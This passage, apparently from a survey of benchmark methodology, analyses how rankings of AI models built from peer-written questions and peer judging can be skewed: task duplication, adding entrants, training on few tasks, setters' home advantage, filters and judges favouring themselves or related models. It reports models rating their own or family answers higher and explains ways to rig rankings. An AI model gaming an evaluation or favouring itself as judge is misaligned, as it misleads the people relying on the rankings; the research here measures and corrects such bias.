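Adding the near-copy of task 3 reverses the whole ranking, because the skill that task 3 measures now makes up half of the average instead of a third, and C is by far the best at it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as the repeated puzzles in Agents-as-Peers show.

Counting wins instead of averaging scores does not solve the problem. A beats C on two of the original three tasks. Adding the near-copy ties them at two tasks each, and a second copy would give C a majority.

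Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging, which is unaffected by exact copies of a task. It treats the scores as a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of agents to make the score as high as possible, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to keep it as low as possible. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mixture, and each task's share of the second player's mixture becomes its weight. Copying a task gives the second player no new option, so it cannot change the result.

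In the table, Nash averaging puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. A and C tie at 85.06 and B gets 85, with or without the near-copy. By the general condition, B cannot win because a mixture of 60.5% A and 39.5% C beats it on every task, though by less than a tenth of a point on two of them. The method resists duplication but discards task 2, the task at which A was best.

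On real data it can discard far more tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. They found that the human tied for first place and concluded that the suite contained too many games that suited the programs. When Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight programs, only four of the 54 games received any weight. When they added a human and a player that pressed buttons at random, four games again received weight, but only one of them was among the original four.

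The same thing happened on AgentBench, which tests language models in eight environments such as databases and web shops. Nash averaging gave weight to only two of the eight, with 86.5% going to web shopping, the only environment in which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The method prevents whoever chooses the tasks from gaining by adding copies of a task, but it gives influence to whoever chooses the agents, because the mix of agents determines which tasks count. Lanctot and colleagues also object that an evaluator may have good reason to give one task more weight than another, which a method that ignores copies does not allow.

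### Adding an agent to reorder the others

Under some ranking rules, adding a weak model can change the order of stronger ones. One such rule is the mean win rate, which ranks each model by the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order with four models |
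|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

When only the first three models are compared, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt report 17 wins for model 1, a slip that does not affect the order.) On every task, the first three models keep their relative order and model 4 loses to model 2. A developer could therefore move its model into first place by entering a slightly worse version of it.

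Zhang and Hardt connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four of these conditions: the rule works for every possible set of rankings, a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall, the overall order of two models depends only on their order on each task, and no single task determines the result by itself. Mean win rate breaks the third condition. Comparing each pair by majority satisfies it but may produce no ranking. In the example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, the same kind of cycle as Ann, Ben and Cara's.

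Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven benchmarks that use win rates, then searched the remaining models for the ones that would most disturb the order if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one top model by at least half the length of the ranking. This is a worst case because they chose the additions deliberately, but an agent that sets the criteria could do the same.

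Rankings also changed more on benchmarks whose tasks ranked the agents differently. If every task ranks the agents the same way, a setter has no power over the order, but any one task would then give the same ranking as the whole benchmark. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for patterns of disagreement between tasks that are regular enough to escape the impossibility, much as a committee avoids cycles when its options differ in only one respect. *Metritocracy* (2025) adapts ideas about fair representation from committee elections to choose which metrics to keep when an evaluator shortens a benchmark.

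Lanctot and colleagues recommend a voting method called maximal lotteries, which gives each agent a probability of winning instead of a fixed place. It chooses the probabilities so that no other lottery would beat them on balance in head-to-head comparisons. In the nine-task example, model 1 gets 5/9, model 2 gets 1/9 and model 3 gets 3/9, whether or not model 4 takes part. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the other agents' shares either. Of the nine voting methods they compared, only maximal lotteries had this protection against copies, always chose a Condorcet winner if there was one, and kept the same winner when two separate sets of tasks that agreed on it were combined.

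However, copied tasks still change the head-to-head results, and so can change the lottery. Nash averaging ignores copied tasks, even though *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes it as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries in a more general form. It can do this because its game can set agents against tasks, while maximal lotteries set agents against each other after the tasks have been counted up.

Elo ratings do not even protect against copied agents. Balduzzi and colleagues consider three agents in a cycle, where each beats the next 90% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. When a second copy of one agent joins, the agent it usually beats loses 63 points and the agent that usually beats it gains 63, although no agent plays differently.

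### How many tasks a developer has to win over

A developer who cannot choose the tasks can still train a model on them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to bribing voters, because training on a task moves the model up that task's ranking without changing the order of its rivals. The paper calculates the smallest number of tasks each model would need to train on to rank first. The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score, though real training would often achieve less.

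The results cover 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks that the median model would need.

| Ranking rule | Effect of a copied task | Effect of an extra agent on the others | Share of tasks needed (MMLU; BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Can change the order | None | 28%; 54% |
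| Median score | Can change the order | None | 40%; 50% |
| Mean win rate | Can change the order | Can change the order | 78%; 92% |
| Pairwise majority | Can change the order | None on any pair, but cycles can occur | 51%; 50% |
| Maximal lotteries | Can change the lottery | None if it is a copy | Not calculated |
| Nash averaging | None | None if it is a copy; otherwise can change the task weights | Not calculated |
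| Elo | Can change the order | Can change the order, even if it is a copy | Not calculated |

When models are ranked by mean win rate, finding the smallest set of tasks that puts a given model first is computationally hard in general. That offers little protection against manipulation, since Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for every model in both datasets.

The medians are also a poor guide to the models near the top, which have the most to gain. About 44 of the 4,507 models could reach first place on BIG-Bench Hard under the mean score by training on at most five of its tasks, compared with 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. A setter who replaced existing tasks with its own might need to replace fewer tasks than a developer would need to train on, because the new tasks could lower its rivals' scores as well as raise its own.

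Organisers have to decide which kind of manipulation worries them most. HELM, a widely used collection of language-model tests, first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests use different units. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison. By Gordienko and colleagues' measure, this change protects the ranking against extra entrants but makes it easier to manipulate by training on a few tasks.

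## How to measure whether a setter favours itself

An evaluator needs every agent's results on every setter's questions to separate an agent's home advantage on its own questions from its ability and from the difficulty of those questions.

### The setter-by-answerer table

Each setter writes a set of questions, and every agent answers every set, including its own. Setters should answer in a new session, without the notes they made while writing. Otherwise a setter could multiply two large primes, ask for the factors of the product, and earn full marks from memory. The evaluator then puts the average scores, here percentages, in a table:

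| Setter | Answerer A | Answerer B | Answerer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| C | 65 | 55 | 55 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each agent's score on its own questions. A simple model of the table is

score = set difficulty + answerer ability + home advantage

where home advantage applies only on the diagonal. Set difficulty is the score that an agent of average ability would get if someone else had written the set, so a higher number means an easier set. In this example the three sets have difficulties of 60, 65 and 55, the agents have abilities of +10, 0 and −10, and everyone has a home advantage of 10. A's score on its own set is therefore 60 + 10 + 10 = 80.

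An evaluator sees only the scores and has to work backward. The two most obvious comparisons both give the wrong answer:

| Agent | Own score minus rivals' average on its questions | Score on its questions minus its average on others' questions | Remainder after removing row and column means | Remainder divided by 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 6.67 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 17.5 | 6.67 | 10 |
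| C | −5 | 2.5 | 6.67 | 10 |

Comparing an agent with its rivals on the same questions mixes home advantage with ability. A seems to favour itself heavily because it is the strongest agent, and C seems to harm itself because it is the weakest. Comparing an agent's results on its own questions with its results on other agents' questions mixes home advantage with difficulty, so B seems to favour itself most because it wrote the easiest set.

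Psychologists met the same two problems when they studied people who overrate themselves. *This Examined Life* explains that people who rate themselves above others may really have exceptional personalities, and that people who rate themselves more highly than their acquaintances rate them may have a rosy view of everyone. In 2004 Kwan and colleagues proposed removing two things from a person's self-rating: how that person generally rates others, and how others generally rate that person.

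The equivalent here is to take each diagonal score, subtract its row mean and its column mean, and add back the mean of the whole table. For A this gives 80 − 63.33 − 73.33 + 63.33 = 6.67. The result is too low because the home advantage also raised the means. With n agents, the result is (1 − 1/n) times the true figure, so the evaluator divides it by 2/3 here, or by 11/12 with twelve agents.

This shortcut assumes that every agent has the same home advantage. If A had an advantage of 30 points and the others had none, it would give 20, 5 and 5. The average would be right, but the shortcut would understate A's advantage and wrongly suggest that its rivals had one too. It is safer to predict each diagonal score from the other cells. A beats C by 20 points on B's set, and C scores 50 on A's set, so A should score 70 there. It scores 80, 10 more than predicted. A regression with a separate home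 term for each agent makes this comparison using all the cells at once. It needs at least three agents, because with two it can estimate only the average of their home advantages.

Adding points also works badly near 0% or 100%, where scores can't move much further. For right-or-wrong questions, an evaluator can instead add a home term to the Rasch model. An evaluator can't tell from either version how the setter got ahead. Questions that lower both rivals' scores by 10 points produce the same row of scores as a harder set on which the setter does 10 points better than expected.

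Published measures use different baselines. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared each model's rank under its own benchmark with its average rank under the other two models' benchmarks, for three models in total. Ranks remove most differences in difficulty, so this measure is close to the shortcut above and has the same weakness when home advantages are unequal.

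In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measure a model's self-bias using a human-written benchmark as the baseline. They divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, once on the benchmark it wrote and once on the human one, and subtract the second ratio from the first. A model that scores 66 on its own questions when the average is 60 has a ratio of 1.10. If it scores exactly the average on the human benchmark, its measured self-bias is 0.10. If it has trained on the human questions and scores 15% above average there, the measure drops to −0.05. Yuan and colleagues found negative values for several models and traced them to this kind of contamination.

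### How a filter can create a home advantage

Italian mathematicians were not supposed to set problems they could not solve, and many organisers today discard questions that the setter gets wrong. This sensible rule can by itself give the setter a large advantage.

Suppose two agents each answer half of all questions correctly, and one agent's successes are unrelated to the other's. The setter writes 100 questions without considering its own strengths and answers 50 of them correctly. If the organisers keep only those 50, the setter scores 100% and its rival scores 50%. If they also keep only the rival's questions that the rival answers correctly, the table has 100 in both diagonal cells and 50 in the others. The model's estimate of home advantage is then 50 points for each agent, although neither wrote questions to favour itself.

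*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the general error, called circular analysis or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to choose their cases and to measure them. The obvious remedy is to have the setter attempt the surviving questions again and count only the new answers. How well this works depends on why the setter succeeded the first time:

| How the two equal agents perform | Setter and rival, original answers | Setter and rival, fresh attempt |
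|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance on every question | 100%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Each always answers the same half correctly, and the two halves are unrelated | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| Each has a 90% chance on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, and the halves are unrelated | 100%, 50% | 82%, 50% |
| Both have a 90% chance on the same half and 10% on the rest | 100%, 82% | 82%, 82% |

A fresh attempt removes the part of the gap that came from luck, but not the part that comes from lasting differences in which questions each agent can answer. If all agents find the same questions hard, there are no such differences and the gap disappears.

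Repeated sampling has the same limit. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models set one another questions about the output of a piece of code, and estimated each model's chance of success on each question from many attempts. They tabulated the results for all valid questions, and again for only those on which the setter's success rate was above 55%. In the filtered table, nearly every setter did best on its own questions. Averaging over many attempts had removed most of the luck, but the filter would still favour the setter wherever the models had different lasting strengths.

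The cleanest solution is to save every draft, fill in the table before filtering, and remove only broken questions, using a test that does not depend on any contestant's answers. An organiser who has to keep the filter can measure its effect by applying it to questions the setter did not write. If A's lead over B grows when the organiser filters B's drafts by whether A answered them correctly, the increase comes from the filter, because A did not write those questions.

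The effect reverses when organisers keep the questions that models fail. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks built by a panel of models, where a question stays only if few enough members answer it correctly. A member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the question at the threshold, and then the question stays if the member fails it and is removed if the member solves it. Li proved that a model therefore cannot raise its score by voting, provided that the benchmark scores the same answers it used as votes.

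Li then measured the penalty by replacing panel members with outside models. With panels of eight, a member lost about 4 points on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and 6.5 on MMLU. With 96 members, the loss on BigCodeBench fell to 0.4 points. When Li scored the members on answers to a different version of the prompts, which the vote had not used, about a third of the penalty remained. This is some evidence that new answers remove much of a selection effect but not all. Rerunning the same prompts might remove less, since changing the prompt also changes which tasks a model can solve.

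Filtering questions against one model may have little effect on how well others can guess the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions that were filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick the correct option only 20.4% of the time without seeing the question. GPT-5.6, which had no role in the filtering, did so 51.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 may well be better at guessing from the options, but these questions would exaggerate its lead over Haiku.

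### Other causes of a strong diagonal

If each setter also judges the answers to its own questions, self-preference and home advantage both appear only in the scores it gives its own answers, so no calculation can separate them. Having a program or an outside judge score the answers avoids the problem. Otherwise, the evaluator can leave out self-ratings, as Margalit and colleagues do when they compare home and away questions, or vary the setting and judging roles separately. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues separated the roles by scoring translations of model-written texts with an independent metric, and by having the models judge translations of human-written texts. Self-bias was larger when one model both wrote and judged the test than when it only wrote it.

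To measure a judge's self-preference directly, an evaluator needs some independent evidence of how good the answers are. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three people rate each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and then fitted a regression that amounts to

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference

Leniency is how generously the judge scores all answers, and sensitivity is how closely its scores follow the human ones. Self-preference is the number of extra points a judge gives its own answer over another with the same human score. Family preference is the equivalent for answers from related models. The self-preference estimates were positive for some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B.

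*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes a simpler check, which subtracts trusted reference judgments from the scores a judge gives its own answers. A judge that is lenient to every model would also appear to favour itself on this check, so an evaluator should also look at how it scores other models. Comparing a judge's scores for itself and for others without any reference is worse, because the judge's own work may actually be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the two, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best. After accounting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on any criterion, although the judges varied considerably.

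A judge that could not answer a hard question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from a model of about the same ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Wrong answer keys can produce a home advantage even when a program does the scoring. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time, make unrelated mistakes and never give the same wrong answer. If the setter uses its own answers as the key and repeats them in the test, it scores 100%. Its rival matches the key only when both are right, which happens 81% of the time. With a correct key, both would score 90%. An evaluator can check for this effect by rescoring the answers with a key from an independent source and seeing how far the setter's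 score on its own test falls. Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect by keeping human-written questions and replacing the human key with the model's own. They found that the key contributed more to self-bias than the choice or wording of the questions.

For this purpose it is enough to check disputed keys, as MathDuels does. If every agent gives the same wrong answer as the key, they all gain equally, so the set looks easier but no agent gains an advantage over the others. Keys are more of a concern when questions are filtered for difficulty. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering out easy questions left a disproportionate share of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on.

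The same study found that a filtered set was especially hard for models built on the same base model as the one used for filtering. Being related to the setter can lower or raise an agent's score. If a related agent does unusually well on the setter's questions, the set looks easier than it is, and the statistical model predicts too high a score for the setter, which can hide its home advantage. An evaluator can add a term for model family, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do for judges, or estimate difficulty only from agents unrelated to the setter.

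*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows how to check whether a benchmark favours the model families used to build it. Its filter kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. The analysis therefore compares 15 models from those families with three outside models on each of 2,345 questions. It also tests whether models perform differently on conversations that their own family generated. The comparison with outside models is weak because one unusual model could considerably shift the average of the three.

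Li found signs of a family effect in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its builders removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly, and four of the eight came from the Llama 2 line. Li ranked models on the full set of original MMLU questions and again on only those that were kept. Between the two rankings, 36 pairs of models clearly changed places, and in every pair the one that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. The panel may not explain all of this, because human reviewers also removed some questions. In a more controlled comparison on BigCodeBench, giving one family four of the eight panel seats instead of one lowered the scores of its non-voting members by only 0.66 points.

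Duplicate questions can distort the estimate in either direction. If A and B write the same question, it appears in both their rows and hides some of the difference between home and away. If A repeats a question that suits it, the extra weight inflates its home advantage. Gould and colleagues reject a question if a numerical representation of its text is too similar to that of an earlier question by the same setter. This stops a setter from repeating itself but does not catch questions shared by several setters. An evaluator should group those too and count each group as one task.

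A large number of scores can also hide how few questions there are. In Agents-as-Peers, each setter wrote only 35 questions, but each question received 132 scores from judges other than the answerer, for a total of 55,440 across all setters. The scores for a question are not independent, because any ambiguity in it affects all 132. If an agent answers half of 35 right-or-wrong questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so an apparent home advantage of 10 points could easily be luck.

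To get a realistic margin of error, the evaluator should bootstrap by question. The evaluator draws questions at random from each set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. Each question keeps all its answers and scores. The evaluator then recalculates the home advantage, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Margalit and colleagues resampled their ranking this way but warned that the margins might still be too narrow because some questions were duplicates. Drawing groups of duplicates instead of single questions would correct this.

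### Bias or information?

Even after these checks, evaluators disagree about what a home advantage means. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues call it a threat to the validity of automated benchmarks. Each of their three models came first, on average, in the benchmark it wrote and judged, so anyone who used one of these benchmarks to choose a model would have chosen the model that wrote it.

Gould and colleagues take a more favourable view of questions that suit the setter. Their prompts encourage each setter to write questions that it can answer and its rivals cannot, because such questions expose differences that an overall score hides. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their tournament but answered one question correctly every time, while Sonnet always got it wrong. They also list self-preference among the possible problems with letting models set their own tasks,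 so the two positions are not entirely opposed.

Biologists have long treated home advantage as a finding. To test whether aphids have adapted to their host trees, researchers move them between trees and count their offspring. According to *Local adaptation and rapid evolution of aphids*, Kawecki and Ebert consider the evidence of adaptation strongest when local aphids produce more offspring than outsiders on the same tree. This comparison isn't unfair to the outsiders, because its purpose is to learn where each population does well.

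How to treat home advantage also depends on the evaluator's purpose. If the evaluator is ranking agents for general use or awarding a contract, home advantage is a bias, because the questions should represent the work and not the setter's preferences. The evaluator should then subtract it or leave the diagonal out. If the evaluator wants to map each agent's strengths or find its rivals' weaknesses, home advantage is useful information, provided it reflects a real ability.

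A good way to test whether setter A's lead on its own questions reflects skill is to have someone else write new questions on the same topics, with an independent answer key. If A is better at combinatorics, it should stay ahead on combinatorics problems written by B or by a person. If the lead disappears, it probably came from A's answer key, wording or choice of questions. To test the wording separately, the evaluator can have another model paraphrase the original questions.

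If setter A writes only combinatorics problems, its strength in combinatorics counts for too much, even if that strength is real. An evaluator can report the strength without letting A decide how much it adds to the total.

Someone choosing an agent for one particular kind of work needs to know which agent does best on that work, with any home advantage included, and needs neither reading for that. An agent can have a home advantage without being the best on its own questions. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* found a similar pattern in six species grown in several gardens. In the pooled data, plants produced more biomass at home than away, but the local variety was significantly better than all the others for only one species, and in only two gardens. In the table at the start of this section, C has the same home advantage as A, but a user whose work resembled C's questions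 should still choose A, which scores 65 on them to C's 55.

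## Having every agent write questions in turn

If one agent writes the whole test, its advantage on its own questions can decide the ranking. Rotation spreads that power by having every agent write an equal share of the questions. The agents answer one another's questions, and in some versions their own. The agents or a program then score the answers, and the organisers combine the results into one ranking.

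In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 mark another model's answers to factual questions. Of its 100 verdicts, 18 were wrong, mainly, they thought, because GPT-4 did not know enough about the questions. So they had the judge write the questions too, so that it would know the subject. To avoid having one model examine all the models, including itself, they had four chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna) take turns. Each wrote 100 questions on 20 given subjects and marked the answers of the other three.

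Others soon varied the design. In *Language Model Council* (2024), all the models contribute equally to the test, take it, and judge the answers together as a jury. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *League of LLMs*, ran a league of eight models in mathematics and in programming. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six models write the kind of multiple-choice questions that doctors face in specialist exams. Together with AutoBench and Agents-as-Peers, these studies show how many ways there are to run a rotation:

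| | Answer key | Does the setter answer its own questions? | Who scores the answers | How the scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | None | No | The setter alone | Average over the other three examiners |
| Guo and colleagues | The setter's | No | Every model except the answerer | Points for rank in mathematics, marks out of 100 in programming |
| Margalit and colleagues | None | Yes | Every model except the answerer | Plain average |
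| Loi and colleagues | None | Yes | Every model, including the answerer | Average weighted by the judges' own scores |
| Prem and colleagues | The setter's, if the six models approve it | Yes | Comparison with the key | Share of correct answers |

### How sitting out can help the setter

When each agent sits out its own questions, which seems fair because it knows the answers, the agents no longer all take the same test. In Bai and colleagues' rotation, Claude gave full marks to only 41% or 42% of each rival's answers, while the other three examiners gave full marks to between 92% and 100%. Claude averaged 98% and its rivals between 77% and 80%, but Claude was the only model that Claude never marked. When Bai and colleagues rescaled the marks so that each examiner's best-rated model received 100, Claude led by only 99.7 to 99.3, which shows that nearly all of its apparent lead came from not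 facing its own severe marking.

A setter that writes hard questions benefits in the same way. In each run of the league, every model writes one question and answers the other seven. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, and answerers average *a* on A's question and *b* on B's. Then

A's average − B's average = (b − a) / 7

because A has to answer B's question and B has to answer A's. A therefore comes out ahead if its question was harder. In programming, where judges gave marks out of 100, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and o1 finished within 1.6 points of each other. A difference of 11 points between two of their questions would be enough to produce that gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 10 points over o3-mini is much safer, since the questions would have to differ by 70 points to explain it.

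In mathematics, Guo and colleagues used the Borda count, in which each judge ranks seven answers and gives the best 6 points, the next 5, and so on down to 0. Hard and easy questions carry the same total number of points, so setters gain nothing by sitting out their own hard questions. But a Borda score essentially counts the rivals beaten, so it is as sensitive to extra entrants as the mean win rate. MathDuels also makes setters sit out their own questions, but it corrects for difficulty with the Rasch model.

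The alternative is to let agents answer their own questions. Everyone then takes the same test, but any advantage an agent has on its own questions counts toward its score. If an agent scores *h* points higher on its own set than it otherwise would, its average over *n* equal sets rises by *h*/*n*. Equal advantages don't change the ranking, so only differences in *h* between agents can affect it, and their effect shrinks as more agents take part.

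### How large the home advantage turned out to be

Margalit and colleagues' Agents-as-Peers (first posted as PeerRank) compared the scores that peers gave each model on the 35 questions it wrote with the scores it received on the other 385. On a ten-point scale, models scored an average of 0.039 points higher on their own questions, or about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The difference ranged from +0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

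The average is more reliable than the individual figures because differences in difficulty between the question sets cancel out across all twelve models. Gemini's +0.41 could well reflect easy questions. The same version of Gemini wrote the easiest of the six exams in Prem and colleagues' study. Models averaged 96.3% on that exam, compared with 84.3% on the hardest, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Margalit and colleagues have released their raw scores, so anyone could fit a statistical model to the full table of setters and answerers to separate difficulty from home advantage.

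Even at face value, these differences barely affect the ranking. Each set is a twelfth of the test, so the 0.88-point difference between Gemini and Grok changes the gap between their overall scores by only 0.07 points. The order in which judges saw the answers may matter more. When the organisers kept that order fixed, the model in first position scored 0.39 points higher over the whole test than when they shuffled it. Only one model was fixed in first position, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The published ranking uses shuffled answers with the models' names hidden.

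Several features of the design probably kept the average home advantage small. The prompt asked for "diverse questions for testing AI capabilities" and did not mention rivals or a ranking, so the models had no stated reason to favour themselves. Contests that reward setters when their rivals fail do give them such a reason. The design also had no answer key, which a setter could have got wrong in its own favour, and it did not count self-ratings.

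The models also wrote many of the same questions. Six wrote the puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. The puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball appeared in six phrasings, and the question of how to change a flat tyre appeared in seven. A question that half the models would have written gives nobody much of an advantage. Finally, most answers were good, which left little room for any model to stand out. One of the researchers marked 588 answers by hand and gave 90.3% of them at least 7 out of 10. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

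In the medical study, each setter also supplied its own answer key, which gave it another way to gain. Prem and colleagues found no sign that particular models did unusually well on particular exams (P = 0.22, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 22% of the time), and no consistent advantage for models on their own exams. But each exam had only 50 questions. With about 88% of answers correct, a model's score on its own exam has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of a few points.

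### Writing a good question and answering one

Each setter in the medical study had to write questions until 50 had passed a vote. All six models, including the setter, judged each question along with its five options, answer key and explanation. To pass, a question needed at least four models to call it logically valid and at least four to rate its medical accuracy 3 or higher out of 5.

| Setter | Questions that passed | Score on the final 300-question exam |
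|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 88.3% |

The six exam scores did not differ significantly, but the rates at which the models' questions passed the vote did. DeepSeek had the third-best exam score, although more than half of its questions failed the vote. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have learned little about which model could write a sound question.

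The setters could vote for their own questions, so Prem and colleagues tested whether they favoured them. After allowing for the quality of each question and the strictness of each judge, they estimated that models approved their own questions 0 to 11 percentage points more often, depending on the model. None of these estimates was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though an 11-point bias would be substantial if real. The voting rule limits the effect of any such bias, because on each of the two criteria the setter's vote changes the result only when exactly three of the other five judges approve.

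Guo and colleagues also found that setting and solving questions were separate skills. In programming, o3-mini was the second-best solver, but its questions were among the easiest for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both. The evidence is thin, because each model wrote only five programming questions in total. The method also makes strong solvers look like slightly better setters, because models did not answer their own questions. Gemini's questions were therefore answered only by weaker solvers and looked harder than they were. If all the questions had been equally hard, the answerers' overall scores imply an average of about 70 on Gemini's and 75 on those of Qwen2.5-Max, the weakest solver. o3-mini's questions looked easy despite this bias, which makes that result more credible. Henniger and Poesia found the two skills closely linked in their puzzle tournament, so the relationship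 may depend on the task or on what the setters stand to gain.

A sound question can also have an unhelpful answer key. Guo and colleagues present one of Gemini's mathematics questions as an example of professional-level work. The question defines a function of s as the sum of ±1/n^s over the whole numbers n, where the sign is plus if the sum of n's digits in base 3 is even and minus if it is odd. The task is to find the function's value at s = 0 after extending it to that point. Gemini's answer key is an infinite series of logarithms divided by the logarithm of 3.

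The problem has a much shorter solution. Because 3 is odd, the base-3 digit sum of n is odd exactly when n is odd, so the signs alternate and the value is −1/2 by a standard result. Gemini's series also equals −1/2, but Gemini left it unevaluated, so a judge would have to work out that a correct answer of −1/2 matches the key. At least three people checked every question and key in the league and found none that was unsolvable or inconsistent, but that check could miss an unevaluated key like this one. Bad keys probably did limited harm overall, since the rankings stayed largely the same when Guo and colleagues removed the keys from the judges' instructions.

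### Whether the judges favour their relatives

Banning self-ratings does not prevent a judge from favouring other models from the same developer. In the league's programming rounds, the three OpenAI models gave each other's answers an average score of 79.9 and other models' answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues note that the OpenAI models' real ability may explain part of this gap.

Their published averages allow a check. From the overall scores and the family scores, one can work out what the remaining judges gave the same answers:

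| Family | Gap in the family's own scores | Gap in the other judges' scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (three models) | +9.0 | +7.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek (two models) | +0.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 |

Each gap is the average score for the family's answers minus the average for everyone else's, excluding self-ratings. OpenAI's models showed a 9-point gap in favour of OpenAI answers, but the other judges also preferred those answers by 7 points, so only about 2 points look like family preference. Guo and colleagues saw no notable gap for the DeepSeek models, but these models appear to have favoured each other at least as much as OpenAI's did, because the other judges rated DeepSeek's answers below the rest. These differences have no margins of error and may be due to chance.

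An effect this size would matter little in the league. An OpenAI answer receives two of its seven scores from related models, so a 2-point preference from each raises its average by about 0.6. The effect would matter more in a cohort where one developer supplied most of the judges. Philipp (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, also found that some judges gave higher scores to models with a related architecture, so an organiser should not assume that judges are independent.

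### Whether AutoBench entrenches a majority taste

AutoBench gives some judges more say than others. All judges start with equal weights. After each round, the program recalculates them as

judge's weight = its own average score so far / sum of all models' average scores

and uses the new weights to average the next round's scores. Loi and colleagues describe this as amplifying reliable evaluators, but the formula rewards a model for giving answers that its peers like, not for judging accurately. If most models share a taste, they will score each other well and gain weight, which makes their taste count for more.

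Suppose seven of twelve models write long answers and prefer them, while the other five write short answers and prefer those. Each gives 5 points to the style it likes and 1 to the other. With equal weights, long answers average 3.3 and short ones 2.7. Over successive rounds, the majority's share of the weight rises from 58% to 72%, and the averages change to 3.9 and 2.1. Long answers would have won with equal weights too, but the change in weights more than doubles their lead.

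With less extreme preferences, where each model gives 4 points to the style it likes and 3.5 to the other, the majority's share rises only from 58.3% to 58.9%. The real run was much closer to this case. Final scores ranged from 3.58 to 4.17 on a five-point scale, which implies weights between 7.8% and 9.0%, compared with 8.3% for an equal vote. The weighting therefore did little to entrench a majority taste or favour good judges. It could have a larger effect in a cohort whose scores were further apart.

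Loi and colleagues show that a panel of judges works better than a single judge. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the MMLU-Pro ranking, compared with 0.61 for gpt-oss-20b's ranking alone. Loi and colleagues did not compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one, so these results do not show that the weights helped.

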